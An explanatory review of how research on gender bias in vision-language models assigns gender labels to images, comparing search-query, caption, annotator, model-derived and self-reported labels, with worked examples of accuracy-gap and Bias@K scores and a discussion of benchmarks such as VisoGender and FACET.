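# How studies of gender bias in vision-language models define gender: search labels, annotators' judgements, self-identification and clear-cut images

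## How a gender label enters a study of vision-language bias

A vision-language model relates images to text. Image search, automatic captioning and chatbots that answer questions about an uploaded picture all use such models. The models learn social as well as visual patterns from very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly taken from the web. Researchers who study gender bias test whether a model works less well for one gender than for another, or shows one gender more often. They must first sort the images by gender, but a photograph rarely comes with a statement of gender from the person in it. They therefore rely on a label, and its source differs from study to study.

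### Models that match and models that write

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model for matching images with text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for a piece of text. The closer the two lists are, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, the better the match. CLIP can't generate text, but a researcher can use it to classify a photograph by scoring it against "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope" and choosing the text with the higher score. A researcher can also use it for image search by ranking many photographs by their scores against one text.

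Other models write text. *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes their usual design as an image encoder of the CLIP type, a large language model, and a connecting module that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can let it write a whole caption, or stop it after "The doctor and" to compare the probabilities of "his" and "her".

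### A typical study

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six text-writing models, and their captioning test follows the common pattern. They took photographs from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with human-written captions, to which earlier researchers had added gender labels. They kept only photographs of a single person with an unambiguous label, and tested on 1,065 male and 1,065 female images. Each model captioned every photograph, and a program searched the captions for words on a male list and a female list. A caption counted as an error if it used words for the wrong gender or for both genders, but not if it avoided gender, for example with "person". The bias score is the error rate on male images minus the error rate on female images.

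Before the researchers added example captions to the prompt, all six models scored within two percentage points of zero. When the same models had to choose between "his" and "her" for single-person photographs from *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of people at work, their scores ranged from −27.5 to +13.0 points. Part of the difference probably comes from the task, since a caption can be written without mentioning gender. Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from one data set or one task.

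This procedure uses gender twice, in the label on the photograph and in the word lists used to classify a caption as "male" or "female". In a third task, where the models answered general questions about a picture, the label only sorted the images into two groups, and an answer could be right or wrong without reference to gender.

### What a photograph can show

The word "gender" has several meanings in this literature. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), written by a US expert panel, defines the terms carefully. It describes sex as a cluster of bodily traits (genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones) that need not all correspond to the same sex. Gender links a person's identity, their outward expression and the expectations a culture attaches to sex traits. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their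 gender. Nonbinary is an umbrella term for identities outside the categories of man and woman.

Computer vision researchers more often use the term "gender presentation" for what the panel calls gender expression, which is how a person appears in gendered terms through clothing, hair, face and posture. Perceived gender is the gender an observer assigns to a person on sight. Pronouns are the words, such as "she" or "they", that a person wants others to use for them. They often match the person's gender identity, but the person has to state them.

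A photograph shows a person's gender presentation and perhaps some secondary sex characteristics, but not their identity, pronouns or chromosomes. Perceived gender depends on the observer as well as the picture, so two observers can disagree without either being wrong. Several teams that build image sets acknowledge these limits. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) asked annotators for "perceived gender presentation", reasoning that nobody can determine gender purely from an image. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) restricts its labels to gender expression for much the same reason.

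*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) states that gender in this study means biological sex, but it takes its labels from gendered words in captions. The caption writers had seen only a photograph, so the labels record perceived gender.

### Five sources of labels

The concrete procedure by which a study turns an idea such as gender into a recorded label is its operationalisation. Five are in use:

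- A query label records the gendered search words that returned the image.
- A caption label records the gendered words that somebody used to describe the image.
- An annotator's label records the gender that a person perceived when asked to look at the image.
- A model's label records the output of another model, which learned from earlier labels or captions.
- A self-reported label records the gender or pronouns that the person in the image stated.

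Studies often combine ways of assigning gender labels. Hall and colleagues used gendered search phrases to find photographs, then labelled the photographs by hand. Wang and colleagues labelled each COCO image from its five captions. An image counts as male if at least one caption has a masculine word and none has a feminine word, and the reverse for female. Every other image counts as "gender-neutral". Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) note in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* that annotators judge gender presentation from visual cues alone, and that the person's own account may differ.

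Models can label gender at a scale that human annotators could not manage. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) assigned perceived-gender labels to about 200 million people detected in a web collection of image-text pairs. They trained their classifier mainly on images on which three other models had agreed. Xiao and colleagues generated the people as well, so their labels cannot misdescribe a real person. They put "male" or "female" in an image generator's prompt, then discarded any picture that CLIP classified otherwise. This check is somewhat circular, because many of the models being tested contain a CLIP-type image encoder and the check removes pictures that are hard for CLIP to classify.

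Gender labels rarely come from self-report. In Sony AI's image set FHIBE, people stated their own pronouns. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) note in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the creators accept the stated pronouns because they cannot validate them.

### Two scores, and what two labels can do to them

Most results in this field are either accuracy gaps or retrieval skews. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on images of men minus its accuracy on images of women. Xiang and colleagues subtract error rates instead, which gives the same number with the opposite sign. To measure retrieval skew, the researcher enters a neutral search query such as "an engineer" and compares how many of the K highest-ranked images show men and how many show women. In the version that Wang and colleagues call Bias@K, the score for one query is the number of images of men minus the number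 of images of women, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), and the final figure is the average over all queries.

In an invented set of 20 photographs of engineers, an annotator has labelled ten as men and ten as women. A CLIP-type matching model picks "his" or "her" for each photograph. It picks "his" for nine of the ten men and "her" for seven of the ten women, so its accuracy is 90% for men and 70% for women, a gap of 20 points. For the query "an engineer", the model's top ten images contain seven men and three women, so Bias@10 is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

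A second annotator looks at the same photographs and disagrees with the first about two of them. Each shows someone with short hair, a hard hat and loose overalls, whom the first annotator labelled "woman" and the second labels "man". The model had picked "his" for both photographs, and both were in the top ten. A cautious researcher might instead set the two aside as unclear.

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Two images set aside |
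|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pronoun, men | 9 of 10 (90%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Correct pronoun, women | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Accuracy gap | 20 points | about 4 points | 2.5 points |
| Top ten results | 7 men, 3 women | 9 men, 1 woman | 7 men, 1 woman, 2 without a label |
| Bias@10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The model and the photographs are the same in all three columns. With the second annotator's labels, the model looks nearly fair at pronouns and twice as skewed in search. Both sets of labels are sound records of what an observer perceived, but if the two engineers are women, using the second set means counting two misgenderings as correct answers.

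The effect can be even stronger when the task has nothing to do with gender. Gustafson and colleagues tested how well CLIP recognises what people in photographs do. It recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when annotators saw more stereotypically female attributes, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they saw more stereotypically male ones. Suppose the invented model had to name the occupation and made its four errors on the same four photographs as before. Moving two images from the women's group to the men's now moves two errors with them. The model's accuracy falls to 9 of 12 (75%) for men and rises to 7 of 8 (87.5%) for women, so a 20-point gap in favour of men becomes a 12.5-point gap in favour of women.

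Another family of retrieval scores compares each group's share of the results with its ideal share. MaxSkew@K divides the first share by the second for each group, takes the natural logarithm, and keeps the largest value. For the first annotator's labels it is ln(0.7 / 0.5), or 0.34. *From Global to Local* (2025) sets the ideal share equal to the group's share of all the images in the experiment, so the labels affect both shares. After the relabelling, men make up 12 of the 20 photographs, and the score is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or 0.41. It would be 0.59 if the ideal share were fixed at one half. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of each logarithm before choosing the largest, so a shortage of women counts as well as a surplus of men. The relabelling raises that version of the score from 0.51 to 1.39.

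The effect of doubtful labels depends on their proportion, which was a tenth in the example. Real studies use far more than 20 images, so two doubtful labels would make little difference. In FACET, which covers about 50,000 people, annotators marked gender presentation as unknown for 11%.

### Three cases behind the word "ambiguous"

An image is ambiguous when its gender cues are missing or conflict. Researchers often put both cases into one category, and sometimes put non-binary people there too, although neither case is evidence about the person's identity.

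Gender cues are missing when the person faces away, is too small in the frame, or wears full protective gear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested only such cases, using more than 800 generated images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When asked to guess male or female in one word, all four mostly answered "male", even for hairdressers (88 to 97% of images), an occupation that is 92% female in the United States. These images have no correct answer, so the researchers report the share of each guess instead of an accuracy gap.

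Gender cues can conflict even when a person is in plain view. The sample documentation in *Data Cards* (2022) gives the examples of someone who presents as predominantly masculine while wearing jewellery and someone who presents as predominantly feminine with short hair. Observers may weigh such cues differently. If they choose "unknown", the label does not distinguish a mixed appearance from a hidden face. The categories used by Girrbach and colleagues have no obvious place for conflicting cues, because "unclear" means that no person is visible or cues are absent, and "mixed" means that several people of different genders are in the frame.

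Being non-binary, by contrast, is a fact about a person and not about a picture. If a non-binary person looks like a woman to every observer, the image is clear-cut but the label "woman" is wrong about their identity. Nor does an unclear image suggest that someone is non-binary, since most people photographed from behind are men or women. Gustafson and colleagues gave annotators a separate option for attributes outside the gender binary, which the annotators used for 95 people. The table of results lists those people as "non-binary", although the annotators could not have seen their identity. Most studies do not address this problem. Of 36 papers on bias in image generators that *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) covers, six looked beyond two genders.

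## Arguments about which meaning of gender a study should measure

If two honest annotators' labels can lead to different bias scores for the same model, as in the engineer example, a study has to choose whose labels to use based on what it is trying to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes a vocabulary for this kind of question from psychology, education and political science.

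### Constructs, labels and error

Jacobs and Wallach describe constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly. A researcher infers a construct such as socioeconomic status from something observable, such as income, and so assumes that income is a fair guide to it. They argue that fairness research tends to treat a construct and its operationalisation (how it is measured) as the same thing, so mismatches between them go unnoticed. For instance, a US tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend counts new arrests in place of new crimes, which misses crimes that led to no arrest and includes false arrests. Gender is not among their worked examples, but the distinction also applies to a photograph labelled "female", because someone inferred the person's gender from their hair, clothes and face.

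Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same answer, while construct validity is the degree to which a label measures what the study says it measures. Jacobs and Wallach show the difference with measurements of a person's height, each of which equals the true height plus an error. The average of many measurements approaches the true height if the errors scatter around zero, but not if they lean one way. Men on dating websites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so a larger sample of profiles makes the estimate more precise but still wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

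Asking 50 people to label a photograph and keeping the majority answer removes slips of attention and odd individual judgements, so the result approaches what a typical member of that group perceives. This makes the label a better measure of perceived gender. As a measure of gender identity, it still has a systematic error, because a woman whom nearly everyone takes for a man will be labelled "man" however many annotators there are. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their scheme, arguing that it matters less for quantitative models. It is the obvious form of reliability to check when people assign labels by looking at pictures, but even perfect agreement would not settle which construct the label measures.

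Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Several of these aspects bear on gender labels. Content validity, for example, concerns whether a measure captures the whole construct, which is hard when people disagree about what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which meaning they are using, but do not require a field to settle on one.

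A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives false reassurance. For example, two risk scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other and share the same flaw. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), every model tested matched the gender that annotators perceived on more than 94% of images. The researchers concluded that the models could identify gender correctly and that the images suited a study of gender bias. The figure is good evidence that models and annotators respond to similar cues, but it is not evidence that either identified people's gender identity correctly, because neither had access to it.

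Discriminant validity fails when a measure picks up another construct by accident. If an annotator labels an engineer "man" partly because of the hard hat, the label already contains some of the stereotype the study is meant to test for, and a model with the same stereotype will look accurate. Jacobs and Wallach also count the social consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, so objections to binary labels concern measurement as well as ethics.

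### The case against reading gender from a picture

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person in a photograph, usually from the face. The papers appeared between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition. Keyes found that 94.8% of them assumed there are only two genders, 72.4% that a person's gender cannot change, and 60.3% that gender shows in the body. Among papers mainly about gender, the last figure was 82.1%. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a face tagged as female was "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

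Keyes then read 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used such software as a research tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or any limit in how the software defines gender. One reported the software's average confidence, about 95%, as a sign of quality. Another compared the output with words in users' Twitter biographies, such as "wife" or "dad", and found a match for 82% of users with female words and 86% of those with male words. These match rates, which are lower than the confidence score, are a rough test of validity, whereas the confidence score reflects consistency at best. Some mismatches may occur because many people use a profile picture that does not show their own face.

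Keyes argues that an error rate which falls disproportionately on one group is discrimination, even if every classifier makes mistakes and trans people are a small part of the population. A system with two outputs misclassifies every non-binary person, because neither output is correct for them. Keyes was writing about software meant for use on individuals, including proposals for alarms at the doors of public toilets and billboards that change with the passer-by. A bias study does not act on the people in its photographs in this way, but when it labels them by appearance and calls the labels "gender", it also infers gender from appearance.

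Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, makes a related case about research on text. Larson asks researchers to say what they mean by gender, use it only where the research question needs it, explain how they assigned the categories, and take care over how they ask people about it. One study Larson criticises found Twitter users through sororities, fraternities and gendered hygiene products, assigned them a gender on that basis, and then tried to predict that gender from their tweets. Researchers using this design can hardly find anything except the stereotypes they used to assign gender.

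Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" but acknowledges its weaknesses. Two people who both write "female" may mean different things by it. A website that offers only two options forces some users to choose a wrong one or leave the question blank, and the missing answers may not be random. In an earlier study, Larson gave participants an empty text box and received eight different labels, which Larson still had to sort into two groups for the analysis. Larson named the groups "Gender F" and "Gender M" to show readers that the researcher had created them.

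A survey by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, examined how far researchers followed such advice. (NLP, natural-language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with text.) They read 176 papers on gender bias in two batches. The share whose methods allowed for only two genders fell from 93.6% in the first batch to 82% in the second, which came from 2020 and 2021. The share that never clearly defined gender barely changed, from 49.2% to 48%. The share that acknowledged that gender is not binary without changing their methods to match rose from about a fifth to a third. A later paper, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), still reports relatively few exceptions to this pattern. Most of them study bias against LGBTQIA+ people, which the field tends to treat as a separate subject from bias against women.

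### The case for perceived gender

These critiques show that a label taken from appearance is a poor measure of identity, but they don't show that a bias study should measure identity. When a model is given a photograph and a neutral prompt, its only information about the person comes from the picture, so identity can affect the output only through what is visible. If two people look alike and are photographed in the same clothes and the same room, the model has no basis for treating them differently, even if their identities differ.

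The same holds for a biased human observer. Larson emphasises self-identification, but gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a teacher treats students differently according to gender. That researcher may need to find out which gender the teacher takes each student to have, because a student's own account would not explain the behaviour of a teacher who has never heard it. Keyes also lends some support by citing sociologists who found that people judge one another's gender from posture, dress and voice, and only afterwards justify the judgement by bodily features. If stereotypes are associated with such cues, a study of stereotyping should sort its images by them.

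Researchers usually give a more modest reason for using perceived gender. Hall and colleagues had no contact with the people in their photographs and so could not know their pronouns. They label people as masculine or feminine in presentation, and avoid "male" and "female" as words for biological sex. Xiao and colleagues also state that they make no claim about anyone's gender identity. Both treat perceived gender as a fallback when better information is missing. The argument from appearance makes a stronger claim, because it implies that researchers studying stereotyping would want perceived gender even if they had a complete set of self-reports.

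The argument for measuring perceived gender relies on annotators' judgements, and Hall and colleagues admit that annotators' choices between masculine and feminine depend on their own biases and experience. The model may also respond to cues that annotators ignore, such as a kitchen in the background, so their labels only approximate what influences the model. The argument also fails when the model receives more than a picture. If the user's message contains the person's name or pronouns and the model disregards them, labels based on appearance won't reveal the mistake.

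### Stereotyped captions, skewed retrieval and misgendering

The argument holds up well for stereotyped captions. A model might write "nurse" for 60% of hospital workers who look like women to observers and 20% of those who look like men, a gap of 40 points. If observers misread one in ten self-reported women and one in ten self-reported men, an exaggerated rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, then sorting the same people by self-report gives 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56% for women and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24% for men. The gap shrinks to 32 points, although the model has not changed, because each self-reported group includes some people whom observers take for the other gender.

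The 32-point figure correctly measures how much more often the model calls women nurses than it calls men nurses, which may be what a hospital's staff care about. Anyone who wants to know how strongly the model reacts to a feminine appearance needs the 40-point figure. *Worst of Both Worlds* (2021), a study of stereotypes in an earlier generation of models, used images of people who identified themselves as male or female, to avoid guessing at gender presentation. That choice respects the people in the pictures, but it does not by itself make the labels better suited to measuring stereotyping, which works through presentation.

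Skewed retrieval is harder to classify, because people object to it for different reasons. One complaint is that people who search for "an engineer" learn from the results that engineers are men. They see only the pictures, so perceived gender is the relevant variable. Another complaint is that women who work as engineers get less exposure than their male colleagues, and could lose work as a result if the search runs over a directory of professionals. For this complaint, self-reported gender is the relevant variable. If observers see seven men and three women in ten results, but one of the seven is a woman, Bias@10 is 0.4 by perceived gender and (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 by self-report. The perceived-gender figure is the right one for the first complaint, and the self-report figure is right for the second. Devinney and colleagues draw a similar distinction for text when they ask researchers to decide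 whether a question concerns individuals or gendered groups.

This score leaves out non-binary people, whichever label the study uses, because it counts only men and women. A search engine that never returned a non-binary engineer could get a perfect score of zero. To detect the omission, a researcher would need self-reports and a score that compares each group's share of the results with its share of the collection.

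Misgendering means referring to a person in gendered terms that do not match their gender, so labels of perceived gender cannot measure it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, half of women and half of men, annotators misread the gender of ten people in each half, and a model's pronouns always match the annotators' labels. The model is 100% accurate against those labels and 98% accurate against self-report, with all 20 errors falling on the people the annotators misread. By either measure, it is equally accurate for men and women. Measuring misgendering therefore requires self-reported labels, but the usual comparison of men with women can still miss it. Researchers also have to examine the results for people whose perceived and self-reported genders differ, which requires both kinds of label for the same photographs.

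Many captioning studies, including that of Xiang and colleagues, count gender errors without using self-reported gender. Such a count is a sound measure of how often captions differ from labels based on appearance. It measures misgendering only if the labels match the people pictured, which is probably true for most of the photographs but false for the people most at risk of being misgendered.

### Entrenching the binary, or hiding the bias

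Using even a well-chosen binary label may do harm. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto-essentialization*, describe the gender binary as a racialised tool of colonial power and argue that automated facial analysis reinforces it. Whether or not one accepts that history, using binary labels also encourages their further use. Devinney and colleagues quote researchers who assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and each new study that does so becomes another reason for the next one to do the same. Keyes found that all 12 papers built on gender-recognition software also treated gender as binary in the rest of their analysis.

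The counter-argument is that bias persists when researchers stop recording gender. Without gender labels, nobody can compute an accuracy gap or a retrieval skew, and a model that misidentifies female doctors as nurses goes on doing so unnoticed. A reviewer of Larson's paper raised this concern about its advice to avoid gender as a variable. Larson agreed that gender is a necessary category when checking for algorithmic bias, and asked that such checks follow the paper's other guidelines from the outset. *Gender in Pixels* (Beretta, 2024), a review of computer-vision research that looks beyond two genders, concludes that attempts to remove gender cues from images often fall short, because the cues appear in the content and setting of the pictures as well as in the person.

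The counter-argument is a convincing case for measuring, but not for using only two categories. A study can offer annotators or participants more options and report the results. The practical difficulty is small samples. If a model were right about 80% of the 95 people whom FACET's annotators placed outside the binary, the 95% margin of error would be plus or minus about eight percentage points. The study could detect a 20-point gap but not a small one, and the result would be about appearance because annotators chose the labels.

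More categories can also bring risks. Beretta asks whether adding non-binary genders to vision systems would expose people to more surveillance, and argues against predicting gender from visual cues at all. The risk depends largely on how the labels are used after the study. A table of error rates by perceived gender harms few people, but a published classifier can be used to control entry to buildings or target advertising. Girrbach and colleagues consider sharing their perceived-gender labels and classifier only on request, with an acknowledgement of the ethical problems. They draw conclusions only about the data set as a whole, not about individuals.

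### What reviews of practice found

For *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) collected 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, listed every database the papers mentioned, and read the documentation of 92 image databases. Of these, 34 contained no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only totals, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 had a label for every image. Only one of the 25 databases with totals cited any source for its categories. Across the whole set, most creators neither cited a source for their definitions of race and gender nor described how they assigned the labels. Race categories varied widely between databases, while gender was nearly always "male" and "female". In one database, the only indication of how gender was defined was in the file names, which began with M for men and W for women.

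This review covers face databases and leaves out some of the image sets that matter most for vision-language models. Scheuerman and colleagues removed COCO from their sample because they classed it as a collection without human subjects, although researchers regularly use its photographs of people to test captioning models. Documentation may well be missing from such sets too, but the review did not test this.

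Beretta searched Google Scholar in August and December 2023 and found 503 records. After removing 130 duplicates and 308 papers that used a term such as "non-binary" in an unrelated sense or mentioned computer vision only in passing, Beretta kept 65. Fifty of them considered more than two genders. Beretta included only papers that acknowledge non-binary gender in some way, so the review cannot show how common binary labels are in computer-vision research as a whole. The high percentages from Keyes describe gender-recognition software, and those from Devinney and colleagues describe research on text, so they cannot show this either.

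Beretta's review examines why researchers leave non-binary people out even when they acknowledge them. The most common reason, given in 12 papers, was that the task made it unfeasible to include them, often because the study audited an existing model or data set that had no non-binary category. Seven papers cited a lack of data, three cited the statistical problem of small groups, and six gave no reason. Ten papers in the review dealt with self-reported gender. Beretta considers collecting it valuable but expensive, and thinks it tends to produce images that are cleaner than everyday ones.

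### How papers from 2026 define gender

The habits that Devinney and colleagues described are still easy to find. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues explained in a footnote that they use binary categories "following previous work" and that these do not capture the full spectrum of identities. The gender labels in their four data sets come partly from manual annotation and partly from words in the accompanying text, and the study groups both under gender. It describes people both as "male" and "female" and as "male-presenting" and "female-presenting". The second pair of terms fits both sources of labels better.

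Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, altered the internal activity of models to see which layers most affect their answers about gender and occupation. They asked each model questions such as whether there was a female nurse in the photo, first with the person's "true gender" and then with the opposite one. The gender labels came from FACET, whose annotators recorded perceived gender presentation, and from a labelled version of COCO that the researchers describe as "verified". If the FACET annotators misjudged someone's gender, the question that uses the "true gender" names the wrong one. A few such errors would hardly change the findings, which concern how the models work internally. But the term "true gender" presents an observer's impression as a fact about the person, and later studies that reuse the labels may treat them as fact.

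Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that treating gender as binary excludes trans and non-binary people and risks reinforcing the categories that fairness research challenges. They attribute the choice to FACET's annotations. But FACET's annotators had more than two options, so the labels were reduced to two groups after annotation.

In another 2026 paper, Marin-Llobet and colleagues avoided the problem by never scoring a model's guess as right or wrong, so their pictures of obscured workers needed no gender labels. This method can measure a model's default assumption, but it cannot show whether the model works equally well for men and women.

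## Image sets built from search queries

Bias tests need labelled pictures of men and women, often in occupations where one gender seldom appears. An image search is an easy way to find them. If a researcher searches for "female doctor", the query gives every result a gender label before anyone on the study has looked at it.

### From "female doctor" to a label

The process begins when someone puts a picture on a web page with accompanying text, such as a file name, caption or headline. That person may know whoever is in the picture, or may have bought it from an agency and guessed the subject's gender. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, an audit of Google's image search, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found that the pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. The text may also be about someone other than the person pictured.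 For example, an article on the shortage of female doctors may include a photograph of a male doctor or a female patient. Many pages never mention a doctor's gender, so a query that specifies gender probably favours pages where gender is part of the topic.

The search engine matches the query against this text. Modern engines can also compare the query with the picture, using a model that relates images to text. In that case the label "female" comes partly from a model, and a benchmark that uses the label tests other models against that model's output.

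The engine then ranks the matches, and conventional pictures have an advantage if it takes users' preferences into account. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson asked people to choose one picture to illustrate an occupation. People tended to choose a competent-looking person of the occupation's majority gender and to avoid pictures that others had rated as weird. The people in the top results for "female doctor" are therefore likely to look more conventional than female doctors in general.

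Finally, the researcher keeps some results and discards others. Suppose the search returns 100 pictures. Ten show no person, eight show only a man, two show someone whose gender viewers cannot agree on, and 80 show someone who looks like a woman. As a record of perceived gender, the query label is wrong or doubtful for ten of the 90 pictures that show people. If the researcher keeps the first five that look right, the finished set contains no visible errors. But the researcher has also excluded the two people whose appearance was unclear and any woman mistaken for a man.

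Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they identify, so a query label does not record identity. It also does not record an independent judgement of appearance, because whoever checks the results has just typed "female" and expects to see women. An independent judge would see the pictures in mixed order without knowing the query. Caption labels have weaknesses too, but a caption writer is at least describing the specific picture.

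### Why existing collections ran short

Researchers put up with these problems because ready-made image collections often lack the pictures they need. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) ran into this in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*. They tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, two early models that turn a word and a picture together into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method adapts a test for text models. For a word w and two sets of attributes A and B, such as lawyers and teachers, it computes

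s(w, A, B) = (average cosine similarity of w to A) − (average cosine similarity of w to B).

The bias is the average score for words such as "man" minus the average score for words such as "woman", divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A bias of zero means that the two groups of words are, on average, equally close to lawyers.

The image version of the test needs equal numbers of pictures of male lawyers, female lawyers, male teachers and female teachers. Ross and colleagues looked for them in COCO and in Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures. Each had enough variety for only two of the 13 planned tests, both comparing men with women, and for none of the tests involving race. For the test on occupations, they found 229 pictures in COCO and 171 in Conceptual Captions. They therefore took top-ranked results from Google Images, which provided enough pictures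 for all 13 tests, including 960 for the one on occupations. The whole set has 10,228 images.

Ross and colleagues do not give the search words or say who decided each person's gender, so a reader cannot tell whether the labels come from queries or annotators. The effect of a wrong label depends on the version of the test. One version pools pictures of male and female lawyers, so mislabelling a lawyer's gender does not change the result. Another compares "man" only with pictures of men at work and "woman" only with pictures of women at work, to see whether visible counter-examples weaken a stereotype. In that version, a mislabelled picture is compared with the wrong word.

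The pictures made little difference. With single-word embeddings, ViLBERT's effect size for occupations was 1.80 in the pooled version and 1.77 with the counter-examples. Ross and colleagues concluded that language contributes far more to the bias than vision. If so, a few wrong labels would hardly have changed the result.

The source of the pictures mattered more. VisualBERT's effect sizes for gender and occupation lay between −0.23 and 0.19 on pictures from COCO and between 0.91 and 1.12 on pictures from Google. Ross and colleagues suggest that bias grows when a model is tested on pictures unlike its training data, and VisualBERT's training data included COCO. Another possible reason is that Google's top results are more stereotyped than COCO's everyday scenes, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

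### VisoGender

Hall and colleagues built their benchmark of people at work by searching Google Images and Pexels, a stock-photo site, between March and May 2023. They started with the occupations in Winogender, an earlier text-only test of pronouns, and searched for gendered phrases such as "a photo of a female doctor and a male patient". They accepted photographs that were free to reuse, had no watermark and showed one or two adults, and usually kept the first five that qualified.

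The finished set has 690 images covering 23 occupations, 230 with one person and 460 with two. Each occupation has ten images of a worker alone with a typical object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope. Five of these workers look masculine and five look feminine. Another 20 images show the worker with a second person, such as a patient, with five images for each of four pairings: both look masculine, both look feminine, only the worker looks masculine, or only the second person does.

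Hall and colleagues ran the searches and also labelled the pictures. They attribute the labels to an "external human annotator", which seems to mean someone other than the person in the picture. The documentation describes the labelling as manual but "based on" the tags of the search queries. The researchers report no figure for agreement between labellers. Their labels are best understood as query labels that they confirmed by eye. Labellers who had not seen the queries could have shown how often the pictures did not match them.

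The set also stores web addresses instead of the pictures. If an address later leads to a different photograph, the old label stays attached to it. Hall and colleagues promised to check the links every six months and set up a form that people in the pictures can use to correct a label or ask for removal.

#### How balancing the set changes the choice of occupations

Hall and colleagues kept an occupation only if they found five pictures for every gender and every pairing. They dropped plumbers, for example, because they could not find five suitable pictures of a feminine-looking plumber with a masculine-looking client.

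For example, if every occupation had 100 suitable two-person pictures, and half of the clients were women whatever the worker's gender, an occupation where 20% of the workers are women would have about ten pictures of a female worker with a female client and ten of a female worker with a male client, so it would stay in the set. An occupation where 8% of the workers are women would have only about four of each and would be dropped.

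The rule removes the occupations whose web pictures are most one-sided. Models trained on web pictures are probably most biased about these occupations, so an average over the remaining 23 likely understates the bias. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the missing occupations are not "missing at random". The rule also makes it harder to find a link between a model's errors and the share of men in an occupation, because the most lopsided occupations would show such a link most clearly. For BLIP-2, a captioning model, the accuracy gap appeared to follow the share of men in each occupation in the US workforce, but correlations that used accuracy for each pairing separately were not significant.

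#### What the 2023 models did

Hall and colleagues tested six matching models and two captioning models. The table gives each model's accuracy at choosing between "his" and "her", with the gap in percentage points in brackets. A positive gap means the model did better on masculine-looking workers. Bias@10, the retrieval score, applies only to the matching models, and Hall and colleagues computed it on the two-person scenes.

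| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders | Bias@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (−14) | 79% (−18) | 36% (−35) | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP, larger training set | 96% (−7) | 77% (−42) | 44% (−32) | 0.08 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller training set | 84% (−27) | 80% (−26) | 46% (−33) | 0.11 |
| SLIP | 77% (+14) | 51% (+12) | 34% (+17) | 0.00 |
| DeCLIP | 87% (+6) | 74% (−14) | 29% (−19) | 0.15 |
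| FILIP | 41% (+6) | 49% (+36) | 50% (+37) | 0.03 |
| BLIP-2 (captioning) | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) | – |
| GIT (captioning) | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) | – |

These figures are now out of date, although Xiang and colleagues still used the one-person photographs in 2026. Most of the models could identify the gender presentation of a person pictured alone. When a man and a woman appeared together, only BLIP-2 did better than chance. Hall and colleagues concluded that captioning models had smaller accuracy gaps than matching models, but GIT, a captioning model, has the largest gap in the table, at 47 points on mixed pairs.

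CLIP chose pronouns more accurately for women, yet it ranked men higher for neutral queries. To see what chance alone would produce, Hall and colleagues assigned the gender labels at random 3,000 times. Bias@10 then varied around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. CLIP and DeCLIP scored about three standard deviations above zero, while SLIP and FILIP scored well within the range expected by chance.

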